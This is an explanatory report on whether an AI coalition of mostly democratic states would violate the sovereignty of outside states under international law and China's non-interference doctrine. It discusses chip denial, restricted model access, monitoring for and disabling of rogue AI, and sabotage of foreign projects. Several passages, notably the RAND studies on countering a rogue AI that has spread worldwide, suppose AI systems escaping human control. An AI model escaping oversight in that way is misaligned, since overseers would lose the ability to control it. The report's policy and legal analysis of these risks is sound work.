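# Sovereignty and non-interference objections to AI coalitions from the states left outside

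## What is an AI entente, and what would it ask of states outside it?

An AI entente is a coalition of mainly democratic states that share their advantage in advanced artificial intelligence with one another and deny key inputs to adversaries. The chief input is specialized computer chips, which the largest AI models need in vast numbers. Supporters want the coalition to use its lead to guard against governments and terrorists who would misuse AI, and against AI systems that escape human control.

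Much of that protection would take effect in countries outside the coalition. Their governments may object that nobody authorized the members to act on their behalf or to limit their development. This objection rests on sovereignty, a state's legal authority over its own territory and affairs, which is equal in law to that of every other state. No group of governments has yet built the whole coalition, so the argument is about a few written proposals and some actions in 2026 that resemble parts of them.

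### Amodei's two essays

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. Democracies would first secure the AI supply chain, build larger systems quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. They would then use their clear, perhaps only temporary, lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries (the carrot). As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

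Countries would receive the benefits offered in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, a much broader commitment than keeping AI safe. Amodei also wanted democracies to supply information and AI services that autocracies could not block or monitor. He imagined every dissident carrying an AI adviser modelled on Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A one-party government would very likely see that as a plan to replace it. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei raised self-determination when he asked how governments in the developing world might come to adopt AI-guided economic policy, but he left the question open.

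By June 2026, Amodei had dropped the word "entente" and expanded the plan. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a global coalition whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules for AI models, and defend one another with AI (drones, cyberdefence and shared intelligence). Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. He argued that the plan was urgent because a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched militarily as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

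Ideologically aligned democracies would start the coalition, and less naturally aligned countries could join once they were prepared to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. Meanwhile, the founders would make membership as attractive as possible and staying out "less and less attractive".

It is unclear how unattractive staying outside the coalition would be, because Amodei describes who would be denied the AI supply chain in two ways. In one sentence it is "those outside" the coalition, and a few lines later it is "adversaries". China would be cut off under either description, but for Kenya or Indonesia the difference determines whether staying neutral means losing access to chips.

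Amodei promised that the coalition would rest on coordination among sovereign states, with each nation keeping "full authority over its own affairs". In context, the promise concerns members, and even they accept conditions on how they police and watch their own citizens. Accepting such conditions is not in itself a loss of sovereignty, since states do so whenever they sign a treaty. States outside the coalition are in a harder position. They keep the right to refuse, but the coalition aims to put those that refuse at a disadvantage, and if the disadvantage is severe enough, the choice is no longer free.

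The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the plan as an alliance of democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Tegmark, had already called the earlier version a mistake even for American security.

Within days, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took the idea to heads of government. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains on 17 June 2026, they asked leaders to back a US-led coalition that would shape international rules for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the governments to jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree on who may use the strongest models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was receptive, but the leaders agreed to nothing concrete.

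On the same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organization open to all countries, and in July China founded one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States has its own grouping on AI and its supply chains, Pax Silica. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they could not also join the Chinese framework.

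### Two other designs

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower problem. It calls on the United States and its allies to find out what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models, and what a model might do if its makers lost control of it. This requires building dangerous capabilities in order to study them, so the paper proposes limiting the work to a small core of countries. The core would grow out of the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Even the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would not be included automatically.

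They also described wider forms of cooperation beyond the core. One is a suppliers' group for computing power, which is feasible because six places (the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel) dominate the hardware supply chain outside China. China would be welcome in that group if it set up its own safety institute. Scientific exchange would be wider still, with groups such as the thirty-country panel on the safety of advanced AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher.

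The four authors also considered a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of 1953 that offered civilian nuclear help to countries that gave up military uses. Leading AI producers would share benefits with states that agreed to regulate their domestic AI activities, and export controls might enforce the deal. They took no position on it. They did warn against arrangements that "formalize divides" between haves and have-nots, though mainly because the supposed haves had not yet worked out their own principles. This objection to the timing would not give the have-nots a say in the rules. In this design, outsiders receive guidance, and perhaps benefits, from institutions whose most sensitive decisions they never see.

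The third design came from Anthropic in May 2026, a month before Amodei's second essay. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is about the rivalry between the United States and China and says little about the terms of coalition membership. It describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies use that lead to set the rules. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese data centres spread, especially through lower-cost markets in the Global South (loosely, the developing and mostly post-colonial states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). To reach the first future, Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and a push to export American AI.

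Third countries matter here as potential customers or as places where companies can get around export controls. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They can do so because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. If Washington closed that gap, an American rule would help decide who may use data centres in other countries.

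The three designs also differ over when to deal with China. Zelikow and his co-authors would open the suppliers' group to it early. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best once the United States is far ahead, and Amodei's 2024 strategy would offer adversaries the bargain only after isolating them. Nuclear history offers limited support for seeking a lead first. Zelikow and his colleagues noted that Washington and Moscow took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement, and did so only after the worst of the confrontation had passed. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI equal to "a country of geniuses" might be a year or two away.

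### What a coalition could do beyond its borders

A stabilization measure is an action that a coalition takes to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it, and that affects outsiders. Six kinds need separate treatment because they require very different things of those outsiders.

1. Chip denial: governments refuse to license exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so that a rival cannot train or run the largest models.
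2. Restricted model access: a government or a company decides who may use the most capable models, for instance by nationality or after vetting.
3. Selective sharing of defensive tools: trusted organizations receive a powerful model early and use it to repair their weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable.
4. Monitoring for rogue AI: agencies watch networks and data centres for signs that an AI system is acting outside human control, and try to trace it to its source.
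5. Repairing or disabling systems abroad: the coalition's operators enter or cut off computers in another country to fix a flaw or stop a running AI system.
6. Sabotage of a dangerous project: agents damage the computers, code or power supply of a foreign AI project before it can produce a system the coalition considers catastrophic.

The United States has had a policy of denying chips to China for several years. The clearest case of restricted access came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter cited national security without giving details and covered even the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

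Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to cooperate on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing them, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". The United States acted alone, without a coalition. Its order was based on citizenship, so for those weeks it treated a German hospital and a Chinese ministry the same way.

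A gentler approach is to share models selectively. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic described the underlying problem as a security priority for "democratic states". In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, provided each met its security requirements. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, relaying the Financial Times, named fourteen countries besides the United States, none of them in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

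Outsiders still gain something, because many of the recipients maintain software used worldwide, and Anthropic intends to expand the programme geographically. A bank in Lagos, for example, would get the repaired operating system but not the model that could find the holes in the bank's own code.

Monitoring and disabling are still mostly proposals. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. This would presumably require data from networks in many countries, whether or not their governments offered it.

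Vermeer, also writing for RAND, went further and examined three ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools built to fight it. The study is preliminary and covers only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. An internet shutdown, for example, would not require the consent of the other countries it cut off.

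Neither Amodei's June 2026 essay nor Anthropic's paper on 2028 proposes sabotage. It still belongs on the list, because a coalition that believed its own warnings would have to consider it if chip denial failed.

### Who is outside, and what they object to

An outside state is any state that is not a member of the coalition, whether it was refused membership, declined to join or was never invited. In practice, outside states fall into three groups.

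The coalition's policy of denial targets its rivals, chiefly China, and aims to make them stop competing for the lead in AI. Unaligned states trade with both sides and want to keep doing so. The coalition would ask them to buy from its members, help enforce export rules within their borders and perhaps adopt its AI standards. A third group of states, never consulted, is mostly small or poor, with no chip industry or leading AI company. The coalition would ask nothing of them, but its actions would still affect them.

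A country can fall into different groups under different measures. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that India was among ten countries that signed a Pax Silica declaration on supply chains in November 2026. India was also on the list of countries whose organizations received the Mythos model. Yet on 12 June the American order shut out Indians along with every other foreign national.

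Outside states can object on grounds of sovereignty or of two narrower ideas that people often confuse. Non-intervention is the rule of international law against coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Non-interference is a wider political doctrine, central to Chinese diplomacy, that states should stay out of each other's internal affairs even when no coercion is involved. If the coalition offered an uncensorable AI service to the citizens of an autocracy, it would violate non-interference, but it would violate non-intervention only if the offer amounted to coercion. If the coalition's engineers secretly repaired a flaw in a foreign hospital's server, they might coerce nobody, but the hospital's government could still object that they had violated its sovereignty by acting on its territory without permission.

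In its simplest form, the objection is that the coalition offers outsiders protection they did not ask for, under rules they did not write. A government can make either complaint without the other, and without thinking the danger is imaginary or the coalition malicious. It might welcome the repaired software but resent that a foreign company chose who got the tool, or it might accept the rules as sensible but refuse to let foreigners enforce them on its networks. Amodei answers that any state prepared to meet the standards may eventually join, but the founders will have written those standards before later members arrive.

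## Which coalition measures would violate another state's sovereignty under international law?

An AI coalition would break no general rule of international law by forming or by refusing to sell chips to outsiders, but it would break several by blowing up a foreign data centre. Most of the legal argument concerns measures between these extremes, such as entering a computer in another country to fix it or switch it off. Whether such measures violate sovereignty depends on how a government interprets the term.

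### The Westphalian idea and its doubtful history

Diplomats and scholars often call a state's freedom from outside authority "Westphalian" sovereignty, after the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. The two main treaties, signed at Münster and Osnabrück, do not mention state sovereignty as a principle of international organization. Neither do the surrounding diplomatic papers, as Oxford University Press (2014) pointed out. The traditional account nonetheless holds that the peace replaced the layered authority of pope and emperor with a system of equal states, each supreme at home.

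Some terms of the Peace of Westphalia even limited sovereignty. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Myth of Westphalia*, which cites Andreas Osiander among other scholars, the peace reduced the authority over religion that German princes had gained in 1555. It also made France and Sweden guarantors of the settlement, including the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, which gave two foreign crowns a legal interest in how Germans governed themselves. Osiander argues that writers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries read their own idea of sovereignty back into 1648. This does little to weaken an outside state's case today, because the rule it needs dates mostly from the twentieth century and is no less binding for being recent.

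The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty*, distinguished several meanings of the word. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent equal. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's own decisions. In a comment for Harvard's Belfer Center, Krasner distinguished both from domestic sovereignty, a state's ability to regulate what happens within and across its borders.

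A state can have full legal sovereignty but very little control over the AI it uses. Kenya, for example, could keep its United Nations seat and its right to pass any AI law it likes while depending on foreign companies for every chip and model. A coalition that cut off those supplies would take away much of Kenya's control but would not change its legal standing, which is what international law mainly protects.

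Krasner also called sovereignty "organized hypocrisy", meaning a long-standing norm that rulers frequently violate. These violations are a good reason to doubt that a frightened coalition would respect sovereignty, but a weaker reason to think the norm has lapsed, because governments that break it rarely claim a legal right to do so.

### The Charter and the Nicaragua test

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorizes it. Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council orders enforcement. An outside state could not rely on article 2(7) alone against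 a coalition, because the article restrains the United Nations rather than individual governments.

The rule of non-intervention that binds governments comes from custom, the general practice that states accept as law. In 1970 the UN General Assembly wrote it into the Friendly Relations Declaration, which bars states from using economic, political or other measures to coerce another state into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. The International Court of Justice (1986) noted that the United States had dismissed a similar 1965 resolution as a statement of political intention but made no such reservation in 1970. Read literally, the declaration's wording could cover a chip embargo meant to make a government change its policy.

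In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the court set out a two-part test for unlawful intervention. An intervention is unlawful if it bears on a matter that the state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and if it uses coercion to influence that decision. In the early 1980s, the United States had trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had mined Nicaraguan harbours. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court found by twelve votes to three that support for the contras met both parts of the test.

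Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had ended aid in 1981, later cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent, and banned trade in May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these steps were lawful on their own but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in a single paragraph, with almost no reasoning. Elsewhere in the judgment, it explained that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal duty requires it to continue.

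A 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the United States and Nicaragua prohibited the embargo. It required a year's notice of termination, which the United States did not give before imposing the embargo. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the judges held that the American president could not be the sole judge of necessity. They found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which the United States had been criticizing for four years, had suddenly made an embargo necessary.

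The Nicaragua judgment is a strong but imperfect precedent for treating chip denial as lawful. It concerned one country's embargo, and Nicaragua could still trade with others. A coalition that controlled nearly the whole supply of advanced chips could do much more harm, so the argument about cumulative pressure would be more persuasive against it. An outside state would still have to persuade a court to go further than the judges did in 1986.

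### Is it unlawful merely to enter a foreign computer?

Soldiers who cross a border without permission violate sovereignty whether or not they damage anything. The International Court of Justice applied this principle to American flights over Nicaragua. Governments disagree about whether it also covers intrusions through a computer network.

In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the UK's Attorney General, rejected the view that international law specifically bans interfering with another state's networks without consent, according to Just Security. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) restated his position. It says that a prohibition needs a clear basis in custom or treaty, and that the general concept of sovereignty supplies none beyond the rule against intervention, so on this view an intrusion that coerces nobody is lawful.

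The opposing camp is split between two views, which Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) called "pure" and "relative" sovereignty. Under the pure view, penetrating a computer on another state's territory without that state's consent is always a violation. Under the relative view, the intrusion must also cause some harm, such as physical damage or a loss of function. Until early 2024, the relative view was more common among states that had taken a position. Its supporters included the United States, Germany and New Zealand, while only France, Iran and Switzerland held the pure view.

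In a common position, the African Union's 55 member states declared that any unauthorized access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, even if it causes no harm (African Union, 2024). They also denied that a state may enforce the law on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, even if the operation damages nothing.

*The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, an EJIL: Talk! post by the official who wrote the first draft, describes the months of consultation behind the position and a Canadian-funded training programme for more than 200 participants. Germany and Britain helped pay for a drafting meeting in Tunisia, although the position contradicts both countries' views on this point. The drafter acknowledges that the position suits African states, which are not among the leading operators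 in cyberspace. The British view likewise suits Britain, which has an offensive cyber force.

Precedent supports the African reading, since an unauthorized overflight is unlawful even if it causes no damage. But states constantly spy through each other's networks, which suggests a narrower rule, and Opinio Juris accepts that pure sovereignty would make all of that spying illegal. Lawfare reported that most states had rejected Britain's outright denial. The law is still forming, and CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* records new positions from Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea in 2025. Supporters of the pure and relative versions at least agree that an intrusion that stops a foreign system from working violates sovereignty.

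### The measures against the law

The table applies these rules to the measures a coalition might take, assuming that the outside state has not consented.

| Measure | Effect on the outside state | Likely legal result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip denial | Loses access to goods | Lawful but unfriendly | A trade treaty that promises access |
| Restricted model access, selective sharing | Loses access to a service, or never gets it | Lawful but unfriendly | A treaty promise of equal treatment |
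| Conditional membership | Must change policy to gain benefits | Usually lawful but unfriendly | Threats severe enough to count as coercion |
| Monitoring from inside its networks | Foreign agents enter and copy data | Disputed: unlawful under pure sovereignty, lawful under the British view | Damage to the system |
| Repair of its systems | Foreign agents enter and alter software | Disputed, for the same reason | A repair that makes the system fail |
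| Remote disabling | A system stops working | Unlawful under pure and relative sovereignty | Loss of essential services, which makes it unlawful under the British view too |
| Physical sabotage | Equipment or buildings destroyed | Unlawful use of force in all but minor cases | Security Council authorization, or self-defence against an armed attack |

Lawyers call a lawful but unfriendly act "retorsion". *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech by Suella Braverman, then British Attorney General, gives economic sanctions and exclusion from international groupings as examples. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models was probably retorsion too, unless it breached a treaty. The rule against intervention binds only states, so it does not apply when a company chooses its own customers unless a government is directing the choice.

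Membership terms are harder to classify. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found no customary rule against a state coordinating its foreign policy with another's. That finding protects both the coalition's founders and any government that prefers to join WAICO, the Chinese-founded organization. The draft American letter warning 35 countries against joining both frameworks was aimed at this free choice, which satisfies the first part of the Nicaragua test. The test also requires coercion, and after the court's ruling on the embargo, it is difficult to describe withdrawing a benefit that nobody owed as coercion.

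It is easier to argue that economic pressure is coercive under the African Union's reading. The African Union lists economic measures among the possible means of intervention and defines coercion as a policy designed to impose restraints on a state's will. The target need not lose all freedom of choice, and the attempt need not succeed. Under that definition, Amodei's aim of making life outside the coalition "less and less attractive" would arguably be coercive. The African Union does not settle how much economic pressure is too much, and it calls for further study.

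A coalition may also attach conditions to a sale. For example, it can refuse to supply a data centre in Malaysia unless the owner and the government agree to inspections, but it may not send inspectors in uninvited.

Much software repair raises no legal problem, because the maker issues a corrected version and the user installs it. Anthropic's partners could use the Mythos model to fix widely used programs in this way, without accessing any computer abroad. The law is disputed when a coalition's operators enter a foreign hospital's server to apply a fix that the hospital has been slow to install. Britain would see no violation, because the operators coerce nobody. For the African Union, the entry would be unlawful even if it saved the hospital from an attack the next day. Under relative sovereignty, the entry would not be a violation unless the repair did damage, such as crashing the server.

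Disabling a system has fewer defenders. Braverman said that a foreign state may not coercively disrupt systems such as hospital computers and national energy supplies, even without using force. A shutdown of the global internet, which RAND's Vermeer examined as an option against a rogue AI, would disrupt such services in many countries, including some where no copy of the AI was running. It might also count as a use of force. Britain asks whether a cyber operation's effects resemble those of conventional weapons, while the African position, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, mentions operations that permanently disable critical infrastructure. The National (2026) still describes the threshold for force as a legal grey area.

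Sabotage through code is the only form of sabotage with a serious legal defence. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They thought this was unlikely to amount to force. Whether it was a prohibited intervention would depend on its purpose, particularly whether the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right. They concluded that a carefully designed operation might break no rule. Their argument works only if international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that it does, so in their view the operation would be unlawful as soon as it entered a computer in China.

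Secrecy helps that defence, but deterrence requires the other government to know about the threat. The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible balance in which major powers hold back from destabilizing AI projects because rivals could sabotage them. It presents this as an analysis of incentives rather than a call to attack. But such a threat works only if it makes the other government change its plans, which looks very much like coercion over a matter that government may decide for itself. If the threat is to bomb the site, article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat as well as the bombing.

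In 2026 Iranian forces bombarded the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, hitting data centres among other targets. Just Security concluded that the bombardment had started an international armed conflict between Iran and those two states. A coalition that bombed a foreign AI project should expect the same legal consequence.

### Must a state stop a dangerous AI project on its own territory?

A coalition accused of violating sovereignty can reply that, under international law, a state that claims exclusive control of its territory must not knowingly let others use it to cause harm abroad.

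Two cases established the duty. Fumes from a metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used this way if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The *Corfu Channel* case, decided in 1949, arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for failing to give warning.

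The duty clearly covers a government that knowingly lets criminals use AI on its territory to attack foreign hospitals. A laboratory training a model that might one day escape control is a harder case, because no harm has crossed the border yet. The technology's power alone does not make the project unlawful. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the only limits on a state's armaments are those it has accepted, and it would be odd if general international law were stricter about software.

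The best argument for extending the duty comes from the law on environmental harm. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, drafted articles on preventing cross-border damage. They define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is close to what people fear from advanced AI. But the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". A toxic leak qualifies, but it is uncertain whether a program that copies itself through foreign networks would.

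*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from human rights law. Courts have required states to protect life against natural disasters, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage outside their borders. The paper concludes that the same principle covers threats to life from AI development. This is reasonable, but it relies on an analogy with dangers whose causes are much better understood. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that existing theory and institutions are still inadequate for dealing with basic questions of responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm.

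The main dispute would be over what the state hosting the project knew. The African Union accepts that the Corfu duty applies in cyberspace, but says it requires a state only to take feasible steps within its means, not to guarantee success. It also says that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knows what happens there. A government whose own scientists consider a project safe has not knowingly permitted harm just because American scientists disagree. The coalition could strengthen its case by sharing its evidence, but that might reveal how to build the dangerous capability.

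According to Völkerrechtsblog, the UK government holds that state practice has not yet established a specific duty of due diligence in cyberspace, whereas the European Union and the African Union both affirm one. Britain is therefore poorly placed to demand that another state control a dangerous project. The African Union's position gives a coalition firmer grounds for that demand, but it forbids the coalition to intervene in that state to control the project itself.

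The duty also binds coalition members, so Kenya could cite Trail Smelter against the United States. The US government would find it hard to plead ignorance, because American companies train the most capable models and publish warnings about what such systems could do.

### Would a breach let outsiders act?

In Corfu Channel, the court also held that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty when the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines after the explosions without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The court held this even though Britain was the victim of a real breach and had lost sailors. The judges warned that, in practice, a right to intervene in this way would belong to the most powerful states. The African Union quoted that warning 75 years later to explain its position on cyberspace.

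A wronged state may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits to make the wrongdoer comply. The UK government says countermeasures must be necessary and proportionate and may not involve force. A state injured by an AI project abroad might therefore disable some of the project's computers over a network, if the operation did not amount to a use of force.

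Timing is a serious obstacle to countermeasures, which a state may take only in response to a wrong that has already occurred. Under the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. For a runaway AI, that could be too late. A coalition might instead cite an earlier failure, such as a refusal to assess the risk or notify neighbours, but it would first have to show that the law requires those steps for AI.

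The coalition would also need an injured member to take countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that wrongs against El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica could have justified countermeasures by those countries, but not by the United States. Some governments want to relax this restriction. Estonia argued in 2019 that other states should be able to take countermeasures to help a victim of cyberattacks. *States' Discourse on Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Delerue, 2025) traces the debate this revived. Braverman left open the possibility of such help for states too weak to respond alone, but she was speaking of help that the injured state had requested.

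Self-defence permits force only against an armed attack that is under way or, as many states accept, imminent. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, thought China's AI development extremely unlikely to qualify. A state may use force to defend another only if the victim also declares that it has been attacked and requests help. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice noted that El Salvador had made its request public only in August 1984, long after American operations began. This requirement matches the complaint of states that never asked for a coalition's protection. A coalition could not claim to be defending Kenya, for example, if Kenya had not requested help.

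Necessity is the plea best suited to a catastrophe that has not happened yet. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of others. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of the plea in a dispute over dams on the Danube because the feared damage was too uncertain, but it accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough. A coalition would have to prove that the danger from AI is certain enough while experts still disagree about it. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, and a state that helped to create the danger cannot plead it, which could rule out the country whose companies lead AI development.

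The safest legal route is to get states' consent in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that expressly provides for "Protective Actions" against projects to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Governments that signed could accept limits on their own development and agree to inspections. But the treaty would not bind a state that stayed out, and it could not authorize force against that state where the UN Charter forbids it. Unless that state had launched an armed attack, the coalition would need authorization from the Security Council, where China and Russia each have a veto.

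## What does China's non-interference doctrine hold, and how does Beijing apply it to AI?

China's doctrine of non-interference is broader than the legal rule against coercion. Under the doctrine, a public rebuke or a loan with political conditions can be as objectionable as a threat. Chinese diplomats have been writing it into their AI policy since 2022, and it applies to most of what an AI entente would do.

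### From a Tibet trade agreement to cyber sovereignty

The doctrine's founding text is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India put in the preamble to a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. *Xi's speech at conference marking 70th anniversary of Five Principles* (Xinhua, 2024) lists them as respect for each other's sovereignty and territory, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence.

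The People's Republic was then five years old. The United States did not recognize it, and the rival government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations. A promise of mutual non-interference was valuable to a government whose enemies hoped it would fall. In the agreement, India also treated Tibet as a region of China. The two countries nonetheless fought a border war in 1962.

In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia and agreed on ten principles. They repeated the rule against interference and added that no country should put pressure on others or use collective defence to serve the particular interests of a big power. These additions could support an objection to an AI entente, but the principles also support states that join a defensive coalition. The same list protects each nation's right to defend itself "singly or collectively", and Pakistan,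 Turkey and the Philippines, which all attended, belonged to American alliances.

Beijing did not always follow these principles. Into the 1970s it armed communist rebels in Burma and backed others elsewhere in Southeast Asia. But Chinese leaders still treat the principles as the basis of their diplomacy. Xi (2024), in *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, called their launch an "epoch-making achievement".

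China has also applied the doctrine to the internet. In December 2015 it proposed four principles for governing the internet worldwide, the first of which was "respect for cyber sovereignty", according to China Daily. In practice this meant that each government could decide what its citizens read online, as China already did through the Great Firewall, its system for blocking foreign content. Few other countries embraced this approach at first, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Since then, democracies such as India and Indonesia have also turned to internet shutdowns and content blocking, mostly for domestic reasons.

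### What the doctrine adds to the legal rule

Beijing can treat criticism alone as interference. In November 2025 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, expressed concern about China's military build-up and its growing nuclear arsenal but made no threats. Beijing still told them to stop interfering in its internal affairs (Xinhua, *China urges G7 to stop interfering in its internal affairs*, 2025). A court applying the Nicaragua test would not agree that this was interference, because the test requires coercion.

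Conditions on aid can also count as interference. On this view, Western lenders interfere when they ask for elections or audits. Chinese leaders have promised since the 1960s to lend and build abroad without political conditions, and Xi repeated the promise to African governments in 2018. China does expect its partners to break off official relations with Taiwan, but it regards that as a matter of its own sovereignty, not as a condition on theirs.

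Chinese officials are similarly suspicious of groups that define themselves by ideology, because limiting membership to democracies implies a judgment on every government left out, even if the group never addresses those governments.

All three extensions apply to Amodei's proposals. He would ban coalition members from using AI for repression, which makes the supply of chips subject to a domestic political condition. The coalition's founding members would share an ideology. Beijing would probably object most to his proposal for an uncensorable AI adviser for dissidents.

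A doctrine this broad is hard to apply consistently. If criticism counts as interference, Chinese officials interfere whenever they condemn another country's AI policy, which they often do. They can reply that export controls and alliances concern foreign relations, while a country's political system is its internal affair. That reply is fair, but it weakens their complaint about the G7, because a growing nuclear arsenal is not a purely internal matter either.

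### How non-interference entered China's AI texts

China's early statements on AI contained little of this doctrine. Huang writes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that much of a paper the foreign ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022 could have come from an American organization. In two newer points, the ministry called for regulation suited to "national conditions" and denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. The United States had imposed sweeping chip controls on China a month earlier. In July 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that a certain developed country was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony.

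Xi announced the main text that October, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It asks AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

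The Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is stricter than the English text in two places. The English opposes using AI technologies to intervene, while the Chinese opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势), which describes the leading country and few others. The Chinese also requires suppliers to accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they serve, a clause missing from the English. A company that followed this clause could not sell a model in Kenya and then insist that only American courts may hear complaints.

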